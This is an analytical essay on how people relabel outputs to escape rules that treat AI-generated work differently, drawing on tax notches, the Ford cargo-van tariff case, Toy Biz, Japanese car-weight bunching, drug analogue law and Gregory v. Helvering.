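# Relabeling under rules that treat AI-made outputs differently

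## What it means for a rule to turn on whether AI made something

An origin-based rule treats an output differently depending on whether AI or a person produced it. Some of these rules withhold a benefit, such as copyright, from AI-made work. Others impose a burden on it, such as a mandatory label, an audit or an exclusion from insurance cover. In both cases, whoever holds the output has a reason to prefer one classification over the other. Relabeling means changing an output's description, marks or production process to move it into the better-treated category.

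Suppose a writer gives a chatbot her notes for an article about a town's drinking water, gets back a 1,500-word draft, and spends an afternoon correcting it and rewriting about a third. If she sells the article in a book through Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing service, she must tell Amazon that the text is "AI-generated". Amazon's *Content Guidelines* apply that label to any text an AI tool created, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". If she had written the draft herself and asked the chatbot to tighten it, the text would be "AI-assisted" and she would not have to tell Amazon about the tool.

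A European news site that runs the same article must inform readers if the text is AI-generated content on a matter of public interest "without human review or editorial control", according to a European Commission press release (2026). An afternoon of editing may therefore take the article out of the rule. If the writer registers her copyright in the United States, she will normally have to disclaim the passages that the chatbot wrote and can claim the rest.

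Inconsistency between two regimes is not necessarily a problem, as *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies* (Cauble, 2017) concludes after examining financial instruments that count as debt for tax purposes and as equity under bank capital rules. A bookshop, a legislature and a copyright office have different reasons for asking about a writer's use of a chatbot. But "AI-generated" therefore has no meaning apart from a particular rule, and the same statement by a writer can be true under one rule and false under another.

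### Triggers, tests and notches

A rule's trigger is the fact that makes it apply to an output. Amazon's rule applies if an AI tool created the text. The European rule applies, roughly, if AI generated the text and no person took responsibility for it afterwards.

Rules also differ in how someone decides whether the trigger is present. A bright-line test depends on one fixed, easily stated fact, such as a weight, a date or the presence of a mark. A functional test depends on what a thing does or how it actually came about, which someone has to judge case by case. Amazon's definition is close to a bright line, since neither the hours of editing nor the quality of the result affects whether a work meets it. "Human review" is a functional test because somebody has to judge whether the review was a real one. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *EU AI Act update*, reads the Commission's guidelines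 as requiring substantive review rather than a cursory check.

Few tests are pure examples of one type. Amazon also classes text as "assisted" if the author wrote it and then used a tool to "edit, refine, error-check, or otherwise improve" it. A chatbot asked to improve a rough page may return one with hardly any of the original sentences left. The guidelines don't define how much improvement amounts to creation.

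Whichever test a rule uses, the outcome is usually all or nothing. This creates a notch, a term from tax economics for a point where a tiny change in a thing's features causes a jump in its legal or tax treatment. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, gives the example of an American credit for retirement savings. A married couple with an income of $30,000 got back 50% of up to $2,000 in deposits, and a couple with $30,001 got back 20%, so one extra dollar of income could cost $600. Slemrod calls this a quantity notch, because the tax T jumps when the tax base B reaches a certain size. In a characteristic notch, the tax T(B, C) also depends on a list of characteristics C, and it jumps when one of them crosses a line. Indonesia, for example, taxed motorcycles less than cars, and manufacturers responded with a three-wheeled "motorcycle" whose long rear benches helped it seat up to eight passengers.

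Origin-based rules create characteristic notches, where a small change in a thing's features can abruptly change how the rules treat it. A functional test does not remove these notches. Slemrod notes that the tests separating debt from equity weigh many features, yet tax law still treats a corporate liability as one or the other. Lawmakers can sometimes make the change more gradual. When Congress extended a tax credit for first-time home buyers in 2010, it replaced a hard income limit with a phase-out. A copyright disclaimer has a similar effect, since the author loses only the AI-written part of the claim.

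One large difference between these tax lines and a line drawn at AI is that tax law sorts goods by observable characteristics, as *A Characteristics Approach to Optimal Taxation* (2017) observes, while AI origin is a fact about the past that may leave no trace in the output. An inspector can count the wheels on a vehicle, but a person and a chatbot may write the same article word for word. Unless a mark or a record survives, the authority depends on what the maker chooses to tell it. Tax data give some idea of what happens when people report the deciding fact themselves. Slemrod cites work by Shanthi Ramnath on the savings credit, which found that reported incomes bunched around the notches, especially on returns with business income, a figure over which taxpayers have more discretion.

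### Forms of relabeling

People can move an output across such a line in several ways.

- A false statement: the writer tells Amazon that no AI tool created any of the text.
- Silence: she sends the article to a magazine that asks contributors to declare AI use, and declares nothing.
- Describing generation as assistance: she says that the chatbot "helped with the editing", when it wrote the first draft.
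- Adding a human step: a news site has an editor go through each AI draft so that the European duty to label it falls away.
- Removing a mark: an illustrator takes a screenshot of an AI-made picture, and the metadata that recorded its origin does not carry over.
- Reverse relabeling, which is presenting human-made or genuine material as AI-made because that category is treated better: a politician dismisses an authentic and embarrassing recording as a deepfake.

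Only some of this is wrongdoing. Giving a false answer to a question that the law or a contract entitles someone to ask is concealment, and it is unlawful where a statute imposes the duty to answer truthfully. Amazon's guidelines are a private company's terms, so a false answer there is first of all a breach of those terms. Changing how one works to qualify for better treatment is lawful restructuring. The writer who reads Amazon's definition, uses the chatbot only for ideas and then writes every sentence herself has done what the rule permits. Adding a human step counts as restructuring if the editor reads and corrects the draft, but if the editor clicks "approve" on forty articles a minute, the site has changed only its paperwork.

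A writer who asked a chatbot to improve her rough page may not know which box to tick. If the rule is unclear about such cases, her choosing the convenient box is not evidence of deceit. Tax lawyers have long distinguished lawful avoidance from unlawful evasion, and Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, credits Leo Katz with the word "avoision" for conduct that nobody can confidently place in either category.

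These distinctions determine what a piece of evidence can prove. If far fewer authors declare AI use than surveys or detection software suggest, the gap could reflect lying, a real change in working methods or confusion about the question. Tax economists face the same difficulty when they find taxpayers bunched just below a threshold where the tax jumps. Slemrod argued in earlier work that bunching within the narrow brackets of the American tax tables was a symptom of evasion. In Jerusalem, by contrast, the municipal property tax rose by 1,682 shekels a year once a flat exceeded 120 square metres, and Slemrod repeats an anecdote that some people bought two smaller adjacent flats and knocked down the wall between them. Those owners made a real and presumably expensive change. Bunching on one side of a line is therefore not enough to prove relabeling, which also requires independent evidence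 of how the output was made and some sign that the person described, marked or made it differently because of the rule.

### When relabeling pays

Analysis of dishonest relabeling usually starts with an economic model of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could gain by using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this account, offenders face different costs and benefits from other people but need not have unusual motives.

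Let G be the gain from the better category, c the cost of relabeling, p the chance of detection and F the penalty. Honest labeling is the baseline, with a value of zero. Someone who relabels gains G, pays c for certain and pays F with probability p. If the person keeps the gain even after being found out, relabeling pays when

G > c + pF.

Suppose a magazine pays $1,000 more for an article it believes a person wrote (G = 1,000). A writer spends $50 worth of time smoothing out a chatbot's turns of phrase (c = 50). The magazine catches 2% of relabeled articles (p = 0.02), and its contract sets a penalty of $5,000 (F = 5,000). The expected penalty is $100, which brings the total expected cost to $150 and leaves the writer $850 ahead on average. To remove the incentive, the magazine would have to raise c + pF to $1,000. It could do this by raising either the detection rate to 19% (950/5,000)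 or the penalty to $47,500 (950/0.02).

Both remedies multiply the original figure by nine and a half, so they are equivalent to someone who cares only about average winnings, but they may differ in practice. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe that changing the probability of conviction affects the number of offences more than changing the punishment does. Detection also costs money, and in Becker's model the cost of enforcement rises with the probability of conviction. Writing a penalty into a contract costs little, but a magazine that threatened freelancers with a $47,500 penalty over a $1,000 premium might have trouble collecting it or finding freelancers willing to work for it.

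The result depends little on the assumption that the writer keeps the gain. If discovery also costs her the $1,000, the condition becomes (1 − p)G > c + pF, and the detection rate needed for deterrence falls only from 19% to about 16%. But if losing the gain is the only sanction, so that F is zero, the magazine would have to catch 95% of cases. Amazon, for example, threatens in its guidelines to reject or remove books that break them. Taking a title off sale stops future earnings, but it deters little if discovery is rare.

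For lawful restructuring there is no penalty term, so the condition reduces to G > c. The definition of the trigger strongly affects c. Under Amazon's definition, no amount of editing turns a chatbot's draft into assisted work, so qualifying honestly for the better category means writing the text oneself, which may take days, when a false answer on a form would get the same result. The European exception makes honest compliance easier, because one can pay an editor. By ruling out editing as a way to comply, a strict definition may make lying relatively more attractive.

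Among other things, the formula omits reputational damage, which can be far greater than any formal penalty. Pollman describes how London's transport authority refused Uber a new licence in 2017, partly because companies in the Uber group had used a software tool elsewhere to evade enforcement. Uber won a licence on appeal the next year, but for a shorter term than normal and only after accepting new oversight. Pollman adds that public disapproval works only when the public can see the conduct, which is a serious limit when a chatbot's draft leaves no visible trace.

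The model also leaves out honesty. Many people will not sign a false statement for $850, so a model that assumes everyone acts only on expected gain will predict more relabeling than occurs. The size of that error has to be measured, and it probably differs between a novelist and a content farm.

Uncertainty about the rule is harder to handle because it can lead to both too few declarations of AI use and too many. A writer who thinks there is a 50% chance that the rule covers her article will halve the penalty she expects, from 100 to 50, and may risk not declaring AI use. A more cautious writer whose text falls outside the rule may declare AI use anyway for fear of a penalty.

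### Regulatory arbitrage

Legal scholars call much of the lawful part of this behaviour regulatory arbitrage. Victor Fleischer's 2010 article *Regulatory Arbitrage* sets out a general theory of how well-advised parties restructure deals to escape regulatory costs without unduly changing the underlying economics, according to the abstract published by TaxProf Blog (2010). These parties exploit "a gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its regulatory treatment", a phrase Pollman quotes from the article. Fleischer's example is a company that would be easiest to govern as a Delaware corporation but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, without changing its business. Fleischer argues that such planning is rational as long as the regulatory savings exceed the added transaction costs, which is the condition G > c.

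Fleischer also listed legal, professional, ethical and political constraints on the practice, along with transaction costs. The legal constraints include anti-avoidance provisions, which apply to a deal's substance rather than its form. Fleischer rated the professional and ethical constraints as almost trivial in practice. That judgement is about lawyers who plan lawful transactions for corporate clients, and it would be rash to apply it to an author deciding whether to lie on a form.

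Most relabeling of AI output resembles what Pollman, following Annelise Riles, calls categorical arbitrage, in which an activity stays in one jurisdiction but moves to a functionally similar legal category. Pandora, the internet radio company, bought a terrestrial radio station to change its category and pay lower music royalties. A publisher that hires an editor mainly to escape a labeling duty does something comparable. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, finds little agreement on what the concept covers and complains that some writers use it as a catch-all for legal avoidance. A false statement about who wrote an article is better called evasion than arbitrage.

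Fleischer's idea is also harder to apply to AI than to the Bermuda company. Arbitrage presupposes that two things are the same in substance and differ only in how the law treats them. If only an article's text matters, then a human article and an identical AI article are equivalent, and a rule that separates them creates an artificial gap. But if the rule exists because human authorship itself matters, as copyright's reward for authors arguably does, then origin is part of the substance and the two articles are not equivalent.

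Where the gap does exist, trading will not close it. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, contrasts regulatory arbitrage with financial arbitrage, in which traders buy the cheaper good and sell the more expensive one until the prices meet. If a share costs a bank $101 to hold, including the cost of the capital it must set aside, and an equivalent derivative costs $100.50, the fifty-cent difference will last as long as the capital rules differ. Partnoy concludes that scholars should stop describing regulatory arbitrage as "perfectly legal" and should ask, among other things, whether the parties reasonably believed that their transaction deserved the better treatment. The magazine's $1,000 premium is a private policy rather than a regulation, but it could persist in much the same way. When one writer collects it by relabeling, it is still available to the next, until the magazine changes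 its terms or stops believing its contributors.

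## Trucks, toys and heavier cars: older rules with a bright line

Governments sorted goods into better- and worse-treated categories long before AI, and the resulting disputes show how companies respond. Ford altered its cargo vans only for customs inspection, so that it could import them as passenger cars. A toy company changed only how it described its product, arguing that Marvel's superheroes were not human. Japanese carmakers permanently made their cars heavier to qualify for easier fuel-economy targets. In all three cases the rule depended, or seemed to depend, on something an official could check by looking at the product or weighing it.

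### Rear seats that nobody used

When Ford began importing the Transit Connect from Turkey in 2009, the United States charged a 2.5% duty on passenger vehicles and 25% on cargo vans. On a $20,000 van, for example, the difference is $4,500. Ford sold the model as a five-seat wagon and a two-seat cargo van, but it shipped both with a second row of seats.

In *Ford Motor Company v. United States*, Judge Wallach (2019) describes what happened to the cargo vans. Ford built each one to order, so it knew before assembly which ones would end up without rear seats, and it gave them a different digit in their identification numbers. Before anyone had ordered or built the vans in the disputed shipment, Ford signed a contract with a company at the port to remove and discard every second-row seat. The vans cleared customs with the seats in place. Then, still inside the port, workers unbolted the seats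 and belts, fixed a steel panel over the footwell and laid a cargo mat on top. In some vans they also replaced the side windows with solid panels. Customs found that removing a seat took less than a minute and covering the floor took less than five.

Ford made the seats cheaper over time. The earliest vans had rear seats much like the wagon's. During the 2010 model year, Ford dropped the headrests and the mechanism for folding the seat forward. It later removed four of the seven seatback wires, which were there for comfort, and stopped painting the visible parts of the frame. Ford's engineers concluded that the changes to the wires and fabric did not affect compliance with federal safety standards, but the company did no consumer testing. It also considered fastening some windows with tape so port workers could remove them more easily.

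Import specialists in Baltimore noticed that Ford was entering the vans as passenger vehicles and then immediately converting them, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *HQ H220856* (2013). The agency ruled that they were cargo vehicles and applied the 25% rate. Ford sued over a single shipment from December 2011 and won in the Court of International Trade's *Ford Motor Co. v. United States* (2017). The court found it immaterial that Ford removed the seats after importation and called its conduct legitimate tariff engineering, which means designing a product to qualify for a lower duty.

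That decision rested on a 1912 Supreme Court ruling that customs officers must classify an article by examining it in the condition in which it arrives. The official notes to the tariff, which guide courts without binding them, list features that indicate a passenger vehicle, including rear seats with belts, side windows and the absence of a barrier behind the driver. Anyone who wanted the lower rate could design a vehicle to match that list.

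The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed the decision in June 2019. It started with the wording of the tariff, which reserves the lower rate for vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons". Courts normally ignore use when a tariff heading simply names an article. But in a 1994 case about the Nissan Pathfinder, the same court had relied on a dictionary that defined "designed" as intended or planned. Wallach concluded that applying this heading requires considering what the maker intended the vehicle for.

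On that reading, the court weighed three kinds of evidence. The basic structure favoured Ford, since the van shared its chassis and drivetrain with the Ford Focus, a passenger car. The rear interior counted against Ford because it had a bare metal floor, no vents, speakers or side airbags behind the front seats, and seats meant to be discarded. The evidence about use was even worse for Ford. Its brochures offered the van with two seats and up to 129.6 cubic feet of cargo space, and its market research had found that the van had little appeal as a personal vehicle.

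Ford objected that the court was looking beyond the condition of the van at the border. Wallach replied that the 1912 rule does not exclude evidence of what a company planned before importation. The distinction is a fine one, because the most damaging plan was a contract about what would happen after importation. The government had also argued that the seats were a "disguise or artifice", a customs concept similar to the anti-avoidance doctrines in tax law. The court decided the case without reaching that argument, so it left open how flimsy a feature has to be before tariff engineering becomes a sham.

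The Supreme Court declined to hear Ford's appeal in 2020, and in March 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million. The Justice Department's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty* describes a scheme covering hundreds of thousands of vehicles between 2009 and 2013. The settlement also covered allegations that Ford had understated the value of some vehicles. Ford admitted no liability and said in a statement that it "strongly disagrees" with much of the government's account, according to a Reuters story carried by The Financial Express, *Ford to pay $365m in US import tariff evasion case* (2024). The courts had ruled that Ford's classification was wrong, but no court found that Ford had committed fraud.

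About $183.5 million of the payment was for lost duties and the remaining $181.5 million was penalties, according to Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay 365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans* (2024). A customs lawyer quoted there called it a "rather gentlemanly settlement". Becker's model of crime gives a rough estimate of the incentive this creates. If an importer that gets caught repays its gain G plus a penalty of 0.99G, and the seats cost next to nothing, relabeling is profitable on average whenever (1 − p)G > 0.99pG, which holds if the chance of detection p is below about 50%. The figure is only illustrative, because part of the money settled the valuation claims and Ford also spent more than a decade in dispute with the government.

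### Superheroes who were not human

Unlike Ford, which had to install a seat, Toy Biz relied on argument alone. It was a Marvel subsidiary that imported action figures from China, and nothing in the judgment suggests that it altered a figure to save duty. In 1994 the tariff was 12% on dolls and 6.8% on most other toys, so reclassifying a $1 million shipment of dolls as toys saved $52,000. Two trade lawyers, Sherry Singer and Indie Singh, had noticed the gap the year before, according to Mental Floss, and later represented the company.

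Their case depended on a change in wording. The old American tariff had covered "dolls" without qualification, and courts had applied it to G.I. Joe. The schedule that replaced it in 1989 covered "dolls representing only human beings". It put toys representing animals or non-human creatures, such as robots and monsters, in a separate category, so the X-Men would not count as dolls if they were not human.

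Customs answered that the figures had heads, eyes, hair, muscles and, in some cases, a nationality, and that a few claws or robotic arms did not make them non-human. Judge Barzilay (2003), in *Toy Biz, Inc. v. United States*, sided with the importer. She read "only" as "exclusively" and held that a figure must do more than resemble a human being to represent one, because the tariff's notes classify angels and devils as toys even when they look mostly human. Under this reading, a single non-human feature keeps a figure out of the doll category.

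The line was clear for many figures, such as Wolverine, who has claws, and Dr. Octopus, who has four tentacles. Customs had already accepted that Spider-Man was a toy because of his mask, while Toy Biz withdrew its claim for Peter Parker, who is the same character without it. But some of the remaining figures had no obvious non-human part. Kingpin is a very large man in a suit, and nothing in his story gives him superhuman powers. Barzilay classed him as a toy because of his small head, his huge hands, the "freakishness" of his appearance and his place in the Spider-Man storyline. She called Mole Man "truly a close call". Customs had also found the line hard to apply. It had classified trolls as toys, but an elf and a figure with small detachable wings as dolls.

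In these cases the judge weighed packaging, story and general appearance, as a functional test requires. A rule with a precise definition can still need a good deal of judgement in borderline cases, particularly when its wording is clearer than the category it names, such as "human being" or "AI-generated".

In a footnote, Barzilay also declined to suggest that a company could escape the doll category just by calling a toy non-human. The X-Men qualified as non-human partly because anyone familiar with the comics already knew them as mutants. The case is a poor example of deceptive relabeling because Toy Biz's description matched what the public believed about the characters, and the company openly asked a court to apply the text of the tariff.

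The dispute took six years, according to Kidscreen's *U.S. judge rules that Marvel mutants are not human* (2003), and the 2003 opinion was the court's fourth in the case. By then the United States had cut the duty on both dolls and other toys to zero, so importers no longer had a reason to care whether a figure like Mole Man was classified as a doll. The ruling mattered only for past shipments, for which Toy Biz was due a refund.

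### Cars that gained weight

Japan sets fuel-economy targets by weight class, with easier targets for heavier classes. Under the schedule in force for most of the 2000s, a car just under 1,520 kilograms had a target of 13 kilometres per litre, while one at 1,520 kilograms had a target of 10.5. Each company had to reach the average of the targets for the cars it sold. Adding ten kilograms to a car just below a threshold could therefore make compliance much easier, while adding them to a car in the middle of a class would not help.

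Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, call this an attribute-based regulation, one that targets a characteristic e (here fuel economy) but bases the requirement on another characteristic a (here weight). A car complies if e ≥ σ(a) + κ, where κ is a constant and σ(a) falls as weight rises. In Japan σ falls in steps, and each step is a notch of the kind Slemrod describes.

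The steps make manipulation visible. If carmakers chose weights only for engineering and commercial reasons, the number of models should vary fairly smoothly with weight. If some of them add weight to get an easier target, they have no reason to go past the next threshold, so models will pile up exactly there, a pattern economists call bunching.

Ito and Sallee looked for an excess of models at the thresholds in official data on all new vehicles sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,100 and 1,700 configurations a year. They sorted the vehicles into bins 10 kilograms wide, left out the bins at the thresholds and fitted a smooth curve to the rest. The curve estimates how many models there would have been at each threshold without the incentive. At 1,520 kilograms under the old schedule, the excess was 285 models and the actual number was 3.75 times the estimate, which implies roughly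 390 models where the curve predicts 104. At 2,020 kilograms, the actual number was 8.5 times the estimate.

The extra models at a threshold must have moved up from lower weights, so the calculation also has to raise the curve below the threshold until the total number of vehicles matches. Ito and Sallee assumed that each of these models came from the class immediately below. This probably understates the weight gain, since some cars in their later data seem to have skipped a class.

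When Japan introduced a new schedule in 2009 with thresholds in different places, the piles moved to the new thresholds. That shift is hard to explain by carmakers preferring certain weights or by several models sharing a platform. A subsidy for individual models that met the new targets began the same year. Most ordinary cars that carmakers redesigned to earn it became both more fuel-efficient and heavier. But the target for the very small vehicles known as kei-cars hardly varied with weight, and most of those that earned the subsidy became slightly lighter.

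This evidence is stronger than most studies of AI labeling can expect to produce. It depends on a regulator that records the deciding characteristic of every product, and nobody records how much of each article a chatbot wrote. Studies of AI labeling could still compare labels before and after a rule changes. If a publisher redefined "AI-generated" and authors' declarations shifted at once to fit the new definition, a change in their working methods would be an unlikely explanation unless it had happened just as fast.

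Ito and Sallee estimate that the policy made 10% of vehicle models heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms, or about a tenth of the car's weight. The 10% is not weighted by sales.

Ito and Sallee estimate the welfare cost from road deaths. Heavier cars protect their occupants but are more dangerous to everyone else. They use an estimate from earlier research that an extra 1,000 pounds raises the probability that a vehicle is associated with a fatality during its lifetime by 0.09 percentage points. For 110 kilograms, or 242 pounds, the increase is about 0.022 points. Multiplying by $9.3 million, their figure for the value of a statistical life, gives a cost of $2,026 per affected car. If a tenth of the five million cars sold each year are affected, the total is about $1.0 billion a year, and each year's cars will be involved in roughly 100 additional deaths over their lifetimes.

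Ito and Sallee call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and their earlier draft put the loss at $700 million. Both versions multiply a share of models by the number of cars sold, and the $1.0 billion leaves out the extra fuel that heavier cars burn. Using sales data from 2005 to 2021, Okajima, Okajima and colleagues (2026) find in *Unintended Consequences of Japan's EcoCar Policies* that cars adjusted to cross a weight threshold gained 31% in relative market share, and that the manipulation added 133,162 tons of carbon dioxide. That is around 8,000 tons a year, which seems modest for a national car market, although the policy was meant to cut emissions.

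The cars weighed what their makers reported, so an inspector who weighed every one would have found nothing wrong. Yet the waste was far greater than in the other two cases. Toy Biz spent money on lawyers, and Ford spent it on seats that were scrapped within days, but a Japanese car carried its additional 110 kilograms on every journey for as long as it stayed on the road. Accurate labels are therefore not enough to show that a rule about AI is working well. If a company pays people to retype AI drafts purely to earn a better label, the label may be accurate even though the retyping benefits nobody.

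### What the bright lines achieved

These lines also had advantages, most obviously that they were quick and easy to apply. Weighing a car takes minutes and does not require knowing why the manufacturer built it that way. An officer who classifies goods as they arrive does not have to follow them out of the port or read the importer's contracts. The Supreme Court's stated reason for the 1912 rule was uniformity, so that identical vans would be charged the same duty whoever imported them and whatever the importer intended.

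After the Ford ruling, businesses missed predictability most. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers asked the Federal Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that it had upended settled principles of classification and created uncertainty about duties. Both groups have a stake in the matter, because their members benefit from lines they can design products around. But the uncertainty is real, and the 2024 settlement includes a term for managing it. If Ford starts importing certain new vehicles within five years, it must ask Customs to rule on their classification. Ford will know its duty in advance, but only after an official has studied the individual vehicle.

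Japan's weight classes evened out the cost of each unit of improvement, which would be much higher for makers of large cars under a single target. In simulations based on their data, Ito and Sallee found that weight-based targets did better than a single target that every car had to meet, although the distortion of weight accounted for about 30% of the total cost. A single target with tradable credits did best, with companies that beat the target selling their surplus to those that missed it. *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018) reports that the weight-based system cost twice as much as the trading system. The cheapest remedy for the weight-class problem was therefore to abolish the classes and let companies trade credits, which would not require officials to judge whether a given car was "really" heavy.

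When a rule has to keep a line, much depends on which fact the line is based on. Wallach's opinion discusses an older case in which an importer shipped bicycles with narrow tyres and wanted them classified as bicycles "not designed for use with" wide ones. The importer asked the court to consider the manufacturer's intent. The court refused and looked at the bicycles' physical design, which allowed wider tyres. A frame is much harder to redesign than a tyre is to swap, so the line held without any inquiry into motive.

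Drawing the line at a fact that is expensive to change has a drawback, however, because a company will spend up to its full gain to cross it lawfully. If crossing costs $10 and saves $1,000, nearly every company crosses and each wastes $10. If crossing costs $900, fewer companies can cross, but each that does wastes $900 to save $1,000.

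## Drug analogues, tax shelters and gig workers: older rules with a functional test

When people keep redesigning products to escape a rule, lawmakers can base the rule on what a product is in substance instead of looking for a fact that is hard to change. The US Congress adopted this kind of test for drugs in 1986, the US Supreme Court for tax in 1935, and California's highest court for delivery drivers in 2018. Such a test makes it much harder to escape a rule by changing a name, but it can also make it harder to know in advance what the rule covers.

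### Molecules that were not on the list

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 restricts drugs by listing them in schedules, so a chemist who slightly altered a listed molecule could have a legal product. Kau's *Flashback to the Federal Analog Act of 1986* describes how two legal professionals made MPPP, a synthetic version of heroin, in the basement of their law office. They failed to control the temperature and acidity of the reaction, and it produced a poison. In 1982 a heroin addict arrived at a clinic in San Jose almost unable to move, with symptoms of advanced Parkinson's disease. Making MPPP was legal, so prosecutors could not charge the makers under federal drug law.

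Congress responded with the Federal Analogue Act of 1986. The Act treats a substance as a Schedule I drug, the most tightly restricted class, if it is an analogue of a listed drug and the seller intends people to consume it. An analogue must have a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a Schedule I or II drug. It must also have a substantially similar or stronger effect on the central nervous system, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. The statute could be read to require only one kind of similarity, but the government conceded in the Supreme Court that it must prove both, as Gorsuch (2015) notes in *United States v. Makkar*.

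Because the rule covered only analogues intended for human consumption, sellers could try to avoid it by labelling their products as something else. In 2011 Stephen McFadden was selling "bath salts", powders that act like cocaine or methamphetamine, to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, for $15 a gram. He often labelled them "not for human consumption", or stated that they contained no listed drug or analogue. But he had also compared them to cocaine and crystal meth when speaking to the store's owner, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), which FindLaw reproduces. The judge told the jury to convict only if he meant people to consume the powders, and it convicted him on all nine counts. The labels did not prevent this because the test concerned his intention, and there was other evidence of that.

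The Supreme Court nevertheless found the judge's instructions incomplete and sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the error mattered. It held that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. They can show that he knew the law controlled the product, even if he did not know what was in it. Or they can show that he knew which substance it was and what features made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act. A label that uses the Act's wording may therefore count against the seller, since it suggests he had read the Act.

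The knowledge requirement matters most for people who are honestly unsure. Iqbal Makkar and Gaurav Sehgal ran a small convenience store in Oklahoma and sold incense that drew police attention. They offered to let state officers test it and to stop selling it until the results came back. Federal prosecutors charged them anyway, and the trial judge kept the jury from hearing about the offer. Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, overturned the convictions because prosecutors had produced no evidence that the men knew anything about the incense's chemical structure. The jury had heard that it could infer this knowledge from what the men knew about the incense's effect. Gorsuch pointed out that Tylenol and aspirin relieve the same pains, yet most scientists put them in different chemical groups.

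This protects people who are confused, but it may also encourage sellers to learn as little chemistry as possible. Prosecutors can still convict such sellers by showing that they knew the product was illegal.

### Can anyone know what "substantially similar" means?

Defendants have repeatedly argued that the Act is too vague to be a criminal law. The case of Benjamin Galecki and Charles Burton Ritchie, who made a smokable synthetic cannabinoid called spice, shows why. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, by their lawyers Felman, Yanes and Breslow (2024), describes how the industry changed its ingredients as the schedules changed. Spice typically contained JWH-018 until the government listed it in March 2011. Manufacturers had switched to AM-2201 by then, and XLR-11 became common before Congress listed AM-2201 in July 2012. XLR-11 was not on any schedule when the two men sold it, before July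 2012, but prosecutors charged them on the theory that it was an analogue of JWH-018.

Chemists for both sides agreed at trial that there is no objective scientific standard for "substantial similarity", and the judge told the jury to give the words their everyday meaning. The jury convicted, and the men received 20 years each, the mandatory minimum for running a criminal enterprise, their most serious offence. The petition also asserts that scientists outside the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) agree that XLR-11 is not an analogue, but this is an advocate's description of the evidence and is easier to dismiss than the agreement between the opposing experts.

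Most courts have rejected the vagueness argument, including the Ninth Circuit in *USA v. Galecki* (2023). The Supreme Court reasoned in *McFadden* that requiring prosecutors to prove knowledge narrows the law and limits their discretion. The Sixth Circuit had earlier relied on the law's human-consumption condition, which leaves people free to use a chemical for purposes such as growing crystals, according to a later ruling on Justia. The Second Circuit treated one of its own 2018 decisions as settling a challenge over α-PVP, a synthetic stimulant.

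These replies explain why a conviction may be fair, but do not help a seller find out beforehand whether a product is legal. Courts have disagreed even about a single chemical. In 2002 a federal appeals court accepted that 1,4-butanediol was an analogue of the sedative GHB, partly because the body converts it into GHB. A federal jury in Chicago found that it was not an analogue. In 1992 a court in Colorado held the Act too vague to apply to a drug called AET. According to the ruling's text on Erowid, the head of a DEA laboratory had written in a memorandum that there was "great diversity of opinion" about whether the Act covered AET. The government then added the drug to the schedules by name.

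The Act also did not stop chemists from redesigning drugs. Twenty-five years after Congress passed it, the spice manufacturers changed ingredients twice in less than two years. Brisson (2020) adds that production has moved from makeshift American laboratories to China, where chemists monitor the schedules closely and American prosecutors can do little. Substitution might have been even more common without the Act, since fear of prosecution may have kept some chemists out of the business.

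For fentanyl, the government eventually returned to a list, this time covering a whole chemical family. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily scheduled every unlisted substance that differs from fentanyl in certain specified ways, and the U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) made this permanent. The class includes thousands of chemicals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). A jury no longer has to decide whether two molecules are similar enough, and a chemist has to do more than make one of the listed changes to avoid the rule. But nobody knows the effects of many of these substances. Critics say the definition covers some that are inactive and misses dangerous opioids with a different structure.

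### A company that existed for six days

A similar problem had arisen in tax law half a century before the Analogue Act. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of the United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in the Monitor Securities Corporation. She wanted to sell those shares for her own profit. If United had given them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. But a shareholder owed no tax on receiving stock as part of a corporate "reorganization". Under the statute, a reorganization included a transfer of assets from one corporation to another if the first corporation or its shareholders controlled the second immediately afterwards.

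The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) gives the sequence:

1. On 18 September, Gregory had the Averill Corporation set up in Delaware.
2. Three days later, United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to Gregory.
3. On 24 September, Averill dissolved and distributed the Monitor shares to her.
4. She immediately sold them for $133,333.33.

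Gregory subtracted a cost of $57,325.45 and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88. The Commissioner of Internal Revenue disregarded Averill and taxed her as if United had paid her a dividend of the full $133,333.33.

The Board of Tax Appeals sided with Gregory because she had done everything the definition required. The Second Circuit reversed that decision in *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), reasoning that facts can match the dictionary meaning of every term in a statute without being what Congress meant to cover. The Supreme Court agreed. It accepted that people may lawfully arrange their affairs to pay less tax, and said it would have ignored Gregory's motive if a real reorganization had taken place. But Averill had never done any business, and nobody had intended it to, so the Court found no reorganization, only a disguised transfer of shares.

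The next taxpayer could also read the opinion and get a good idea of what had been missing. A careful adviser could keep a company like Averill open for a year, rent it an office and let it earn a little money. This would be staged substance, meaning real activity done only to satisfy a test. Staging substance raises c, the cost of relabeling, but a large enough tax saving will still exceed c.

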